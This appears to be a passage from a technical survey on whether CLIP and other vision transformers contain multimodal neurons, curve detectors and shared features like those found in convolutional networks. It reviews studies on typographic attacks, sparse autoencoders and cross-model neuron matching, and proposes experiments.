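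Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, took the opposite approach and examined what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron's direct contribution to the final image vector is negligible in CLIP's ViTs. Removing the neuron isn't very informative either, because other neurons often make up for it. They therefore calculated what each neuron contributes through the attention heads in later layers. Leaving out normalization, the effect of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ is

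$$\phi_n = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w_n\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$, and $w_n$ is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for a head's direct contribution, except that $\alpha_i^{l',h}$ and $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ belong to head $h$ of layer $l'$.

In ViT-B/32, these effects were strongest for neurons in layers 8 to 10. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the shared space could replace its effect with little loss of accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues then wrote each direction as a weighted sum of text vectors. One neuron matched "snowy" and "frost", while another matched "yacht", "cabriolet", and descriptions of a stretch limousine and a Bullmastiff's neck folds.

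They conclude that the neurons are polysemantic. The second example shows how hard this is to judge, because yachts, limousines and cabriolets could share the theme of luxury transport, but the dog doesn't fit it. Either way, the measurement concerns caption alignment, since the words went through CLIP's text encoder and none appeared in a picture. The text labels are also fairly loose, since recovering most of the model's accuracy took up to 128 descriptions per neuron, in a space with only 512 dimensions.

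Gandelsman and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. But they tested a whole layer at a time, so the result doesn't show that the same neuron fires for both photographs and drawings of yachts.

### SAE features for subjects and for writing

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the residual stream of CLIP's ViT-B/32. They ran two experiments relevant to multimodal neurons, but used a different set of features in each.

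In the first, they set one feature to a high value in every patch and recorded which words from a list of 5,000 became better matches for the image. A "dragon" feature moved all the probability to the word "dragon". In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 had a strong effect on a limited set of words, and around 100 behaved like the dragon feature. Steering SAE features could reach about 11% of the words on the list, while steering the same share of the model's own units could reach 1%.

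This is strong evidence of caption alignment because it comes from an intervention, but it doesn't show what activates the features. For example, the dragon feature might respond to dragons in every format, or only to paintings of dragons.

The second experiment was about writing. Joseph and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and made a copy of each with a misleading word on it. They selected the features in the last layer whose average activation was clearly higher on the copies, then added features that pointed in similar directions. The final set had 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them to zero raised accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading labels, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points:

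| Collection | Original model | Without the 495 features |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% |
| Disentangling | 54% | 79% |

The 495 features matter for how the model handles writing. But they were selected by comparing images with and without words, not images with different words, so a feature that fires for any printed text would qualify. Some features qualified only because they resembled the others. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether any of them responds to both the word "tiger" and tigers themselves.

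The two experiments would be much more informative if they used the same features. A researcher could take the 100 or so features like "dragon" and test each one on photographs, drawings and pictures of its word. The training images also matter, because Joseph and colleagues trained their general-purpose SAEs on ImageNet, where pictures of isolated words are rare, so the training did little to favor a joint feature for a written word and its subject.

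The top images from a photograph collection can suggest candidate multimodal neurons but can't confirm them. Suppose a feature's top images include Italian ambulances and a page of Italian writing. The feature looks like a region neuron, but the ambulances have writing on them too. To check, the researcher would need to blank out the lettering on the ambulances and see whether the feature still fires.

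### Attention heads that carry written words

The most thorough research on how CLIP's ViTs process written text has focused on attention heads. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, ranging from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. They added the name of a wrong class to each ImageNet-100 photograph. At every layer, they trained one probe to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the written label.

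The object probes improved gradually with depth. The label probes did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and were over 99% accurate at the end. This shows where the class token acquires information about writing. However, the probes only had to distinguish 100 fixed labels, which they could do from the shapes of the words without information about their meaning.

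Hufe and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They put text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention from the class token to the patches fell on the text. In ViT-B, the heads with unusually high scores were all in the second half of the network. They blocked the heads' contributions to the class token one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head. They kept a head blocked if this improved accuracy on mislabelled images, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1%.

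Hufe and colleagues blocked at most 10.1% of the heads, and accuracy on the mislabelled ImageNet-100 images rose by up to 22.06%. They also adjusted the attention in these heads directly. The written labels had less influence when the class token attended more to itself and less to the patches, and more influence when it did the reverse. This is good causal evidence that the heads carry information about written text to the class token.

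In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, improved on the search by considering what a head copies as well as where it attends. For a random direction $u$ in a head's output, the influence of patch $j$ on token $i$ is

$$A_{ij}\big(V_j(u) - F_i(u)\big).$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $V_j(u)$ is how strongly patch $j$ carries direction $u$, and $F_i(u)$ is the weighted average over all patches. A patch scores highly only if the head attends to it and it supplies more of $u$ than the average patch. Liu and colleagues repeated this for many random directions and compared patches containing text with the rest. They selected heads that scored at least one standard deviation above their layer's average.

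The search covered the last fifth of the layers in five CLIP ViTs, all trained on the LAION-2B collection of captioned web images, and needed only 1,280 images. On RTA-100, reducing the selected heads' attention to the patches had these effects:

| CLIP model | Answers that match the written label | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 30.8% → 12.6% | 56.3% → 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 39.0% → 21.2% | 54.6% → 68.9% |
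| ViT-H/14 | 42.0% → 14.4% | 53.4% → 76.2% |
| ViT-g/14 | 45.8% → 23.4% | 50.3% → 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 32.5% → 15.3% | 61.0% → 75.7% |

In ViT-H/14, a threshold of one standard deviation selected only 15 heads. Liu and colleagues' method had higher average accuracy across the five models than Dyslexify on all four datasets they tested. Written labels still determined 13–23% of the answers on RTA-100, so some of the information must reach the output by other paths.

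Neither study found a counterpart to the Spider-Man neuron. The same heads carry "tiger", "banana" and every other label, so they process written text in general. Multimodal neurons might be found among the MLP neurons that act on the class token after these heads, because those neurons could receive information about both the word and the object from that token.

### Why misleading labels aren't proof

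Written labels mislead every CLIP ViT in these studies, but a model could make the same mistakes without any multimodal neurons. The results above therefore don't prove that CLIP ViTs have such neurons, although Goh and colleagues write that typographic attacks only work on models with them.

Suppose a ViT has one unit that fires only for photographs of pizza and another only for the written word "pizza". Both move the image vector towards the caption "a photo of a pizza". A photograph of a chihuahua adds 3 to the score for "chihuahua", and the word "pizza" written across it adds 5 to the score for "pizza". The model classifies the image as "pizza", even though neither unit responds to both the food and the word.

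CLIP's training could easily produce such a pair, because an image that contains a word often has that word in its caption. Matching the two lowers the training loss whether or not the network also links the word to what it describes.

Networks can develop units that prefer writing without being trained on captions. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50. They showed both networks 40 images each of faces, bodies, scenes and words, plus scrambled scenes and scrambled words. A neuron counted as word-selective if it responded significantly more to words than to each of the other five groups. In the last convolutional layer, 1.34% of neurons were word-selective in the ImageNet network and 2.69% in CLIP.

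Lu and Wang attribute the difference to language, but CLIP also trained on far more images, and probably on far more writing. They left out ViTs because they consider convolutional networks closer to human vision. Their scrambled words are still a good control to borrow, since they help distinguish a response to words from a response to high-contrast strokes.

The type of classifier also affects what we can infer from a typographic attack. The ViT studies classified images by comparing them with captions, so both pizza units in the example would affect the answer. The success rates Goh and colleagues report for RN50x4 came from linear classifiers trained on ImageNet images. A unit that fires only for writing is inactive on most of those images, so training is unlikely to give it much weight. For the written word "meow" to produce the answer "Siamese cat", it probably has to activate something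 that photographs of Siamese cats also activate.

That is better evidence of a shared representation, though the representation could be a direction across many neurons instead of a single neuron. It would be worth running the same experiment on a ViT, using MLP neurons or SAE features as the classifier's inputs and training it on photographs that contain no writing. The classifier should not use the final image vector, because that vector already combines the contributions of separate photograph and word units.

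### No complete test on one ViT unit

No published study appears to have shown one ViT unit photographs, drawings and written words for the same subject. The existing studies each cover part of the test:

| Study | Unit | Photographs | Drawings | Written words | Caption meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasi and colleagues | MLP neuron | Most exciting images | No separate test | No test | Suggested by the theme |
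| Gandelsman and colleagues | MLP neuron | Images with the largest effects | Whole layers only | No test | Measured |
| Joseph and colleagues | SAE feature | Most exciting images | No separate test | Tested for a group of features | Measured for other features |
| Hufe and colleagues | Attention head | Background for the text | No separate test | Tested for writing in general | Effect on the answer only |
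| Liu and colleagues | Attention head | Background for the text | No separate test | Tested for writing in general | Effect on the answer only |

CLIP's ViTs likely have some multimodal features. Photographs of spiders and pictures of the word "spider" both tend to have captions about spiders, so training pushes their image vectors towards the same place. A late-layer SAE trained on enough pictures of both kinds would probably find a feature for what they share. It is much less certain that single MLP neurons respond to both, but testing them would give a more direct comparison with RN50x4.

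### The same term in a language model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, use the term "multimodal neurons" for a different kind of unit. They studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, in a system that also accepts images. The image encoder BEIT, trained without text, turns an image into 196 vectors. A single linear layer converts these into inputs for GPT-J, which writes a caption. Only the linear layer was trained on images paired with text.

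In this system, a multimodal neuron is an MLP unit in GPT-J that responds to something in the image and makes related words more likely in the caption. For example, one unit in layer 14 responds to horses and makes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. Schwettmann and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on the first noun in the caption. Removing up to 6,400 of the highest-ranked units, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of that noun by 80% on average. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers had little effect.

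They also checked whether the linear layer had already translated the image into words. Its output vectors were no closer than random vectors to words describing the image, so the translation must happen inside GPT-J.

These units connect an input image to an output word, so they most resemble the caption-aligned units in CLIP. Nobody tested whether the horse unit also responds to drawings of horses or to pictures of the word "horse". The study is good evidence that a transformer's MLP units can link images to words, but it doesn't show that CLIP's ViTs contain anything like the Spider-Man neuron.

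The term "multimodal neuron" also has a looser use. Ghiasi and colleagues compare a ViT's queries, keys and values to multimodal neurons because they mix many concepts, which is closer to what other researchers call polysemanticity. Anyone searching the literature for multimodal neurons in transformers has to check which meaning a paper uses.

### A matched comparison

A direct test can compare RN50x4 with CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. All three were trained on the same captioned images, and RN50x4's ImageNet accuracy falls between those of the two ViTs. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, can serve as a control.

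The researcher first fixes a list of 200 subjects, including people, regions, emotions and ordinary objects. Each has 20 photographs, 20 drawings and 20 pictures of its name in different fonts, sizes, colors and positions, which makes 12,000 images. The photographs and drawings must contain no writing. The list should leave out subjects that usually have their names on them, such as stop signs and famous brands, because even a network trained without captions could learn to associate the word "stop" with a red octagon from seeing the two together.

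RN50x4 takes images 288 pixels wide, while the ViTs usually take images 224 pixels wide. The words should therefore fill the same fraction of the image in each model, and the letters should be large enough for every model to distinguish them.

For each unit, the researcher records the highest activation across positions in the image. In a ViT, the class token needs a separate record, because the heads that carry writing send it there. Let $r_f$ be the unit's average response to one subject in format $f$. The score for that format is

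$$d_f = \frac{r_f - \mu_f}{\sigma_f},$$

where $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's average responses to the other 199 subjects in the same format. The overall score is the lowest of the three:

$$M = \min\big(d_{\text{photo}},\, d_{\text{drawing}},\, d_{\text{word}}\big).$$

A unit that responds strongly to spiders in photographs and drawings but not to the word has a low $M$. Comparing each word only with other words also removes any response to writing in general. This matters a lot because CLIP's vectors for pictures of two different words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 before Goh and colleagues subtracted the average over 10,000 words.

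Requiring a high score in all three formats makes the test much harder to pass by chance. With 200 subjects, the MLP neurons of ViT-B/16 give about 7.4 million neuron-subject pairs. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 10,000 pairs would exceed a score of 3 in a given format by chance. If the formats were also independent, only about 0.02 pairs would exceed 3 in all three.

Real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the researcher should measure the false-positive rate. One way is to shuffle the subject labels separately within each format. Each neuron keeps its usual range of responses, but photographs of spiders might now be grouped with drawings of Canada and the word "joy". The number of neurons that pass after shuffling is an estimate of how many would pass by chance. As in the earlier tests, the researcher should use half of the images to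 select candidates and the other half to test them.

The researcher should then try new words on the units that pass. For a spider unit, these could include "cider", which looks similar, and "tarantula", which is close in meaning. A unit that responds more to "tarantula" than to "cider" is unlikely to be matching letters. Scrambled versions of "spider" can test whether letter order matters. For a sample of the units, the researcher should also label several hundred ordinary images from all activation levels, as Goh and colleagues did for the Trump neuron.

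The researcher can further test how a ViT neuron responds to words by blocking the heads identified in the typographic studies and showing the images again. If a spider neuron on the class token relies on those heads for the written word, its response to the word should fall sharply, while its response to photographs should change much less. Those studies used models trained on LAION-2B, so the researcher would have to repeat the search for heads in the original CLIP ViTs.

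The researcher should compare how many subjects have at least one passing unit in each model, not whether the same subjects pass in every model. Even CLIP's ResNets differ in which subjects pass, so testing all five would show how much variation to expect. The number of units searched should also be similar, since a ViT has many more MLP neurons than RN50x4 has units in its last convolutional layer. The researcher could compare that layer with one late MLP layer at a time and correct for the remaining difference in size.

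If a late layer of ViT-B/16 has multimodal neurons for about as many subjects as RN50x4, such neurons don't depend on convolution. If the ViT's SAE features pass the test but its neurons don't, a fair comparison requires testing SAE features in RN50x4 too. The ViT might instead have separate units for photographs of a subject and for the written word for it, with both pushing the image vector in the same direction. Written labels would then still mislead the ViT, but it would lack the neurons that Goh and colleagues described.

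DINOv2 could plausibly pass with photographs and drawings but fail with words. That would suggest that the link between words and subjects comes from captions, although DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training images. If DINOv2 also passed with words, the researcher would need to check its training images for labelled pictures, such as posters and book covers, before concluding that the link can form without such pictures.

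## Searching for shared features without naming them first

Tests for curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and the other known findings cover only what researchers had already noticed in a convolutional network. A ViT could pass them all and have little else in common with InceptionV1, or fail them all and still share hundreds of unnamed features with it. Automatic matching instead compares the units of two networks on the same images, and researchers interpret the units afterwards.

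### Matching neurons by their activation maps

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) gave the first well-known method for vision models that includes both convolutional networks and ViTs. It runs the same images through two networks and records an activation map for every unit in every layer, with one value for each position in the image. In a ViT, the units are MLP neurons and each patch is a position. If the maps differ in size, the method enlarges the smaller one. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between each unit $u$ in one network and each unit $v$ in the other:

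$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{i,x}(u_{i,x}-\bar u)(v_{i,x}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(u_{i,x}-\bar u)^2\;\sum_{i,x}(v_{i,x}-\bar v)^2}}.$$

The sums run over all images $i$ and positions $x$, so two units correlate strongly only if they respond to the same places in the same pictures. The method keeps a pair if each unit is among the other's five best matches. This removes one-sided matches, such as those involving a unit that correlates moderately with hundreds of others.

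The study covered eight networks. Five take images as input: a ResNet-50 trained on labels, a ResNet-50 and a ViT trained without labels using DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), CLIP's ResNet-50, and MAE, a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into images. To find shared units, the researchers matched units in each of the five to units in the same GAN and kept the GAN units that had a match in all five. They then merged GAN units that closely matched one another into one concept.

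Around 50 concepts typically emerged from 1,600 generated images. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, contours, shading and skin tone.

Fifty is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of MLP neurons in a ViT, but a concept counted only if it appeared in the GAN and in every network matched to it, and many of the searches used images of a single class, such as churches or Briard dogs. The result is decent evidence that single neurons in convolutional networks and ViTs can respond alike, but it is a poor estimate of how many do.

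### Shared neurons in larger models

In June 2026, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues used a stricter version of the method to study how the number of shared neurons changes with model size (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*). They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with diffusion transformers, which turn noise into pictures, and passed the images to ViTs from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families. Pixio models learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The ViTs ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

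The number of shared neurons followed a power law in the number of neurons $N$:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7.$$

With an exponent of 0.6, a tenfold increase in neurons gives about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%. The fits are close, with an $R^2$ around 0.99, but each vision curve has only three to five points, and the larger diffusion models come from a different family than the smaller ones. DINOv3 showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training puts extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

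Two controls suggest that the matches are real. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend. When the researchers shuffled the image positions for one of the two models, so that the correlations compared unrelated patches, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law through superposition. Suppose that the feature ranked $r$ has an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. A network can give some features clean neurons of their own, but its total capacity for this grows only in proportion to $N$. The best allocation gives feature $r$ a signal-to-interference ratio of

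$$s(r) = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

up to a cutoff $r_0$, and leaves every less important feature mixed with others. The sum of these ratios grows like $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cutoff grows like $N^{1/\beta}$. Separately trained networks mix the leftover features in different ways, so only the clean neurons find partners. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

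The theory also predicts that, as models grow, shared neurons will respond more to a single feature and the rest to a mix of features. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most excited each neuron, with heatmaps, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for shared neurons and fell for the others. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 predicted with 79% accuracy which of ten new images would excite a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. If a search for a neuron described in InceptionV1 fails in one ViT, the trend with size is a reason to repeat it in a larger one.

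Every vision model in the study is a transformer, however, so its results can't show how much ViTs share with convolutional networks.

### When correlation pairs the wrong units

Olah and colleagues warned in 2020 that a fur detector and a dog detector could correlate. A small example shows how badly this can go. Suppose that network A has a unit that fires for fur. Network B has a unit that fires for dogs' bodies, and also a fur unit that misses a third of all fur. Each unit is either on or off at each patch. The researcher compares them on 1,000 patches from photographs, then on 400 patches chosen to separate fur from dogs:

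| Patch contains | Photographs | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Fur on a dog | 200 | 100 |
| Fur without a dog | 10 | 100 |
| A dog without visible fur | 10 | 100 |
| Neither | 780 | 100 |

On the photographs, A's fur unit and B's dog unit each fire on 210 patches, and 200 of these are the same. Their correlation is

$$\frac{0.200 - 0.21\times 0.21}{0.21\times 0.79} \approx 0.94.$$

The correlation between the two fur units is only 0.78. A search that keeps only the best match would therefore pair A's fur unit with the dog unit, and if A has no dog unit, the dog unit's best match in A would also be the fur unit. On the balanced set, the correlation between the fur unit and the dog unit drops to zero, while the correlation between the two fur units is still 0.71.

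Adding more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the activations of the two wrongly paired units would stay correlated. The balanced set, which could include rugs and dogs in coats, works because it breaks the link between fur and dogs. Drawn stimuli do the same for simpler features, since a researcher can change a curve's direction while keeping its color, length and position the same.

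*Rosetta Neurons* gives a real example of this risk. A StyleGAN-XL unit and its partner in the DINO ResNet both seemed to detect dogs' tongues, but also fired on a picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, at the place where it would normally be. The study could sometimes resolve such ambiguities by using the GAN to generate new images that strongly activate a matched pair. In one case, the images indicated that a pair responded to the color red, not to hats.

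The choice of images also affects scores for entire networks. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) maps several models into a common space and scores how similarly they represent each picture. For animal pictures, the scores from a mapping fitted only to animals bore little relation to those from a mapping fitted without animals. Broader image sets seem safer, since the pattern of agreement between groups of models was nearly identical for ImageNet and for THINGS, a collection of object photographs. Dravid and colleagues likewise found about 93% as many matches between OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with generated images as with real photographs, although the two sets of matches overlapped by only about 0.8.

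Correlation can also undervalue a true match. Suppose InceptionV1 and a ViT each have ten curve detectors, each detector fires over a 36-degree range of orientations, and the ViT's detectors are rotated 18 degrees from InceptionV1's. Both sets cover the full circle, but each detector shares only half its range with its nearest counterpart, so their correlation is between 0.44 and 0.5, depending on how many patches contain curves. A threshold of 0.6 would reject every pair. The mutual-match rule has no threshold, but it would keep these pairs only if no other unit, such as a line detector, correlated better.

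Comparing groups of units doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared populations of units whose response patterns either varied continuously or fell into separate clusters. Correlation-based scores were high for both kinds and couldn't distinguish them, including in a test with a ViT. A high score therefore wouldn't show whether a network's curve detectors are evenly spaced across all orientations.

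### One dictionary for several models

Instead of matching finished units, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single SAE on three models at once. Each model $i$ has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same code $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}(x^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat x^{(j)} = W^{(j)}_{\text{dec}}\,z \quad\text{for every model } j.$$

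At each training step, the procedure picks one model at random, encodes its activations for a set of images, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three models from that code. This encourages each entry in the code, such as entry 500, to mean the same thing in every model.

The three models were DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images and captions, much as CLIP did) and a supervised ViT. All three are ViTs, so the study includes no convolutional network, and it uses only their last layers. Reconstructing a model from its own activations explained 59–77% of the variance, depending on the model, while reconstructing one model from another explained 25–45%. The models evidently share some information, but each model's codes lack much of the information in the others.

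Thasarathan and colleagues score universality in two ways. The first, firing entropy, measures how evenly a feature's activations are spread over the $M$ models. If model $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of them, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i.$$

A feature that fires equally often in all three models scores 1, and one that fires in only one model scores 0. Over 1,000 of the 6,144 features had the maximum score. A second peak appeared around 0.6, close to the 0.63 a feature would score if it fired equally often in two models and never in the third.

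The second score measures how often all three models activate a feature on the same patch. High entropy doesn't guarantee this, since a feature could fire 400 times in each model on completely different patches. Among the 1,000 features that contributed most to reconstruction, the score was about 31% of activations on average, and for roughly the first hundred it was 50–80%.

The study reports a strong link between universality and importance. The number of times a feature fired in all three models at once correlated with its contribution to reconstruction at 0.63, and at 0.89 among features that did so more than 1,000 times. Part of this link probably comes from how the features are measured and trained. A feature that fires often has more chances to fire in all three models, and it also contributes more to reconstruction. Training also favors shared features, because a feature that helps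 reconstruct three models reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one.

Whether shared features matter more seems to depend on the method, since other measures of importance give different answers. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between how widely a dimension recurs and how much it contributes to a model's similarity structure (the median correlation within models was 0.08). But when Dravid and colleagues disabled the 2,672 shared neurons they had found in a small language model, about 7% of the total, its predictions worsened much more than when they disabled the same number of other neurons.

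Some of the dictionary's features fired only for DINOv2. Several responded to lines running towards a vanishing point, and others to scenes tilted left or right, objects at different depths, or the corners and top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that these features come from DINOv2's training on different crops of the same image. One of the SigLIP-only features fired for star shapes and for the written word "star", or even some of its letters. It is a natural candidate for the photograph, drawing and word test for multimodal neurons.

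It is hard to know how many of these features exist outside the shared dictionary. When the researchers trained an ordinary SAE on each model, only 23–38% of the universal features had a reasonably close counterpart in it. But ordinary SAEs also learn somewhat different features when only the random seed changes, and the study doesn't report how large that difference is.

### Shared dictionaries with a convolutional network

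Later work has made the sharing stricter. *SPARC* (2025) forces the same dictionary entries to be active in DINO and CLIP. Zhu and Luo's *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further by using the same encoder and decoder for every model. Each model also has a private dictionary for whatever the shared one misses.

They also added a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, to the three models from the universal SAE study. On average across the four models, the shared dictionary alone explained about 54% of the variance, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 62%. ConvNeXt depended least on its private dictionary, which alone explained only 6% of its variance, compared with 11% for the supervised ViT and over 20% for SigLIP and DINOv2. The convolutional network was therefore not the outlier, but ConvNeXt is a modern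 design that borrows many ideas from ViTs, so it is a poor stand-in for InceptionV1.

Even when two models both use the shared dictionary, they can rely on different entries for the same picture. Zhu and Luo tested for this by taking the shared part of one model's representation of a picture and searching for the same picture among another model's shared parts. With about 5,000 pictures to choose from, the right one ranked first in 3% of searches and in the top 50 in 21%, compared with 0.02% and 1% by chance. The models clearly have something in common, but much less than the 54% might suggest.

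Mahner and colleagues made by far the broadest comparison, with 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. For each model, they measured how similarly it represented every pair of 22,248 object photographs, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a non-negative score. They matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models, then averaged each dimension's agreement with its matches in all the other models, correcting for chance. The highest average was 0.54, or 64% of the typical agreement between repeated runs of the analysis on one model.

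Among 64 models trained on the same labelled images, architecture had no statistically significant effect on this score. The estimated effect was small (7% of the variance), but its confidence interval reached 29%. The test also compares only the average scores of convolutional networks and transformers, which doesn't directly show whether the two share features, because a convolutional network could score well mainly by matching the other 98 convolutional networks. Comparing matches within and between the two architectures would test this more directly, and it would take little work because the researchers have published the dimensions for all 162 models.

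Mahner and colleagues also asked people to label 1,059 of the dimensions. Of the most widely shared, 80% grouped photographs by subject, sometimes together with appearance. Of the least shared, 78% had no pattern that people could name. The main analysis used each model's second-to-last layer, where one would expect object categories. At three earlier depths, the widely shared dimensions were still easier to interpret but had less to do with subjects.

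### Curves and frequency borders among the matches

None of these studies reports a matched family of curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors:

| Study | Networks compared | Layers | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rosetta Neurons* | ResNets, ViTs and GANs | All | Contours |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | ViTs | Last | A "curves" feature |
| Zhu and Luo | ViTs and ConvNeXt | Last | Textures |
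| Mahner and colleagues | 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 12 others | Second to last, plus three earlier depths | Dimensions based on appearance |
| Dravid and colleagues | Transformers | All | None reported |

Thasarathan and colleagues optimized an image to activate the "curves" feature in each of the three ViTs, and all three images contained curves. DINOv2 responded most strongly, particularly to larger curves. But this is a single feature for curves in general, not a family of features, and the researchers didn't test whether it prefers an orientation.

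The absence of these families from the studies' results is weak evidence that ViTs lack them. Two of the studies looked only at last layers, while the original detectors are about a third of the way through InceptionV1. Mahner and colleagues' method gives each photograph one score per dimension, which doesn't show where in the picture a curve is. The two studies that searched every layer for matching neurons describe only a selection of what they found, and one of them didn't include a convolutional network.

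A better search would combine matching with drawn stimuli. The researcher would start with the ten curve neurons in mixed3b and the fifteen high-low frequency neurons in mixed3a, and use varied photographs to find the best match for each among all the MLP neurons of a ViT. The maps in mixed3b are twice as wide as those in ViT-B/16, so averaging the larger map down to the same size would be sensible. Otherwise, small differences in position could lower the correlation between units that detect the same thing.

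The drawn arcs and two-texture borders from the earlier tests would then show what each pair has in common. Each ViT partner should prefer nearly the same orientation as its InceptionV1 neuron. If the partners of the ten curve neurons had random and independent preferences, each would have a one in ten chance of falling within 18 degrees of its neuron's orientation, and the chance of all ten doing so would be one in ten billion. Line detectors could still do well on this measure, so the partners would also need to pass the test with upside-down arcs.

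Drawings are harder to design for a matched pair that nobody has interpreted. The researcher can instead put the two units' activations on a common scale and look for the images on which they differ most. In the fur and dog example, these would be the 20 patches that contain only one of the two. Such images are too rare to lower the correlation much, but they are the quickest way to find out that the units detect different things.

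## Separating the effects of architecture, images and training objective

Suppose InceptionV1 and a ViT both pass every test for curve detectors. We would know that both networks have the feature, but not why. Photographs are full of curves, so perhaps a curve detector is useful to any network trained on photographs. Or perhaps both networks have one because they were trained to classify objects, many of which have rounded outlines. To choose between such explanations, a researcher needs networks that differ in only one respect.

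### Three comparisons

Existing models allow three useful comparisons, but each changes more than one thing:

| Networks | What stays the same | What changes | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's ResNets and CLIP's ViTs | Captioned images and objective | Architecture | Patches, attention and position embeddings change together, and model size may change too |
| Supervised ViT, CLIP's ViT and DINOv2 | Basic ViT design | Objective and training images | The two change together |
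| A convolutional network trained on ImageNet or Places365 | Architecture and training method | Images | The labels change too, and both collections consist of photographs |

Comparing CLIP's ResNets with its ViTs is the best available way to isolate the effect of architecture. If a feature appears only in the ResNets, however, any of the differences between the two designs could be responsible. DINO also has ResNet-50 and ViT versions, which provide a second pair trained without captions.

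Comparing the ViTs is more informative when they agree than when they differ. If all three have curve detectors despite their different objectives and training images, neither labels nor captions can be necessary for the feature. If only DINOv2 lacks them, the cause could be its objective, its training images, or a detail of the model, such as the smaller patches and register tokens of the DINOv2 version in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*.

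Two models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) come closer to isolating the training objective. Both were trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, one with labels and the other with DINOv2's method. However, the first was a ViT-B and the second a larger ViT-L, so model size changed along with the objective.

*Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026) changes the training images more sharply than Places365 does. It compares two ResNet-50s trained with SwAV, a method that needs no labels, one on ImageNet and the other on microscope slides of human tissue. Slides have no natural up or down and no distant background for a lens to blur, but they contain many rounded cell boundaries. If high-low frequency detectors come from blurred backgrounds, they should be rarer in the network trained on slides, while curve detectors should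 still form. This prediction isn't certain, because borders between dense and smooth tissue could also produce high-low frequency detectors. The same study includes ViTs trained on slides, so a researcher could repeat the search in both architectures.

A cleaner experiment would train every combination. Two architectures, two image collections and two objectives make eight combinations, or 24 networks with three random seeds each. One collection could be photographs and the other computer-generated scenes that contain only straight-edged boxes. If $y$ is the number of units that pass the curve test, the researcher can calculate

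$$\Delta = \big(y_{\text{ViT, photos}} - y_{\text{ViT, boxes}}\big) - \big(y_{\text{conv, photos}} - y_{\text{conv, boxes}}\big).$$

Suppose the convolutional network has 10 curve detectors after training on photographs and 1 after training on boxes, while the ViT has 9 and 0. Both differences are 9, so $\Delta$ is zero and the choice of images has the same effect in both architectures. If the convolutional network instead had 10 curve detectors after training on either set of images, convolution itself would seem to make them more likely to form.

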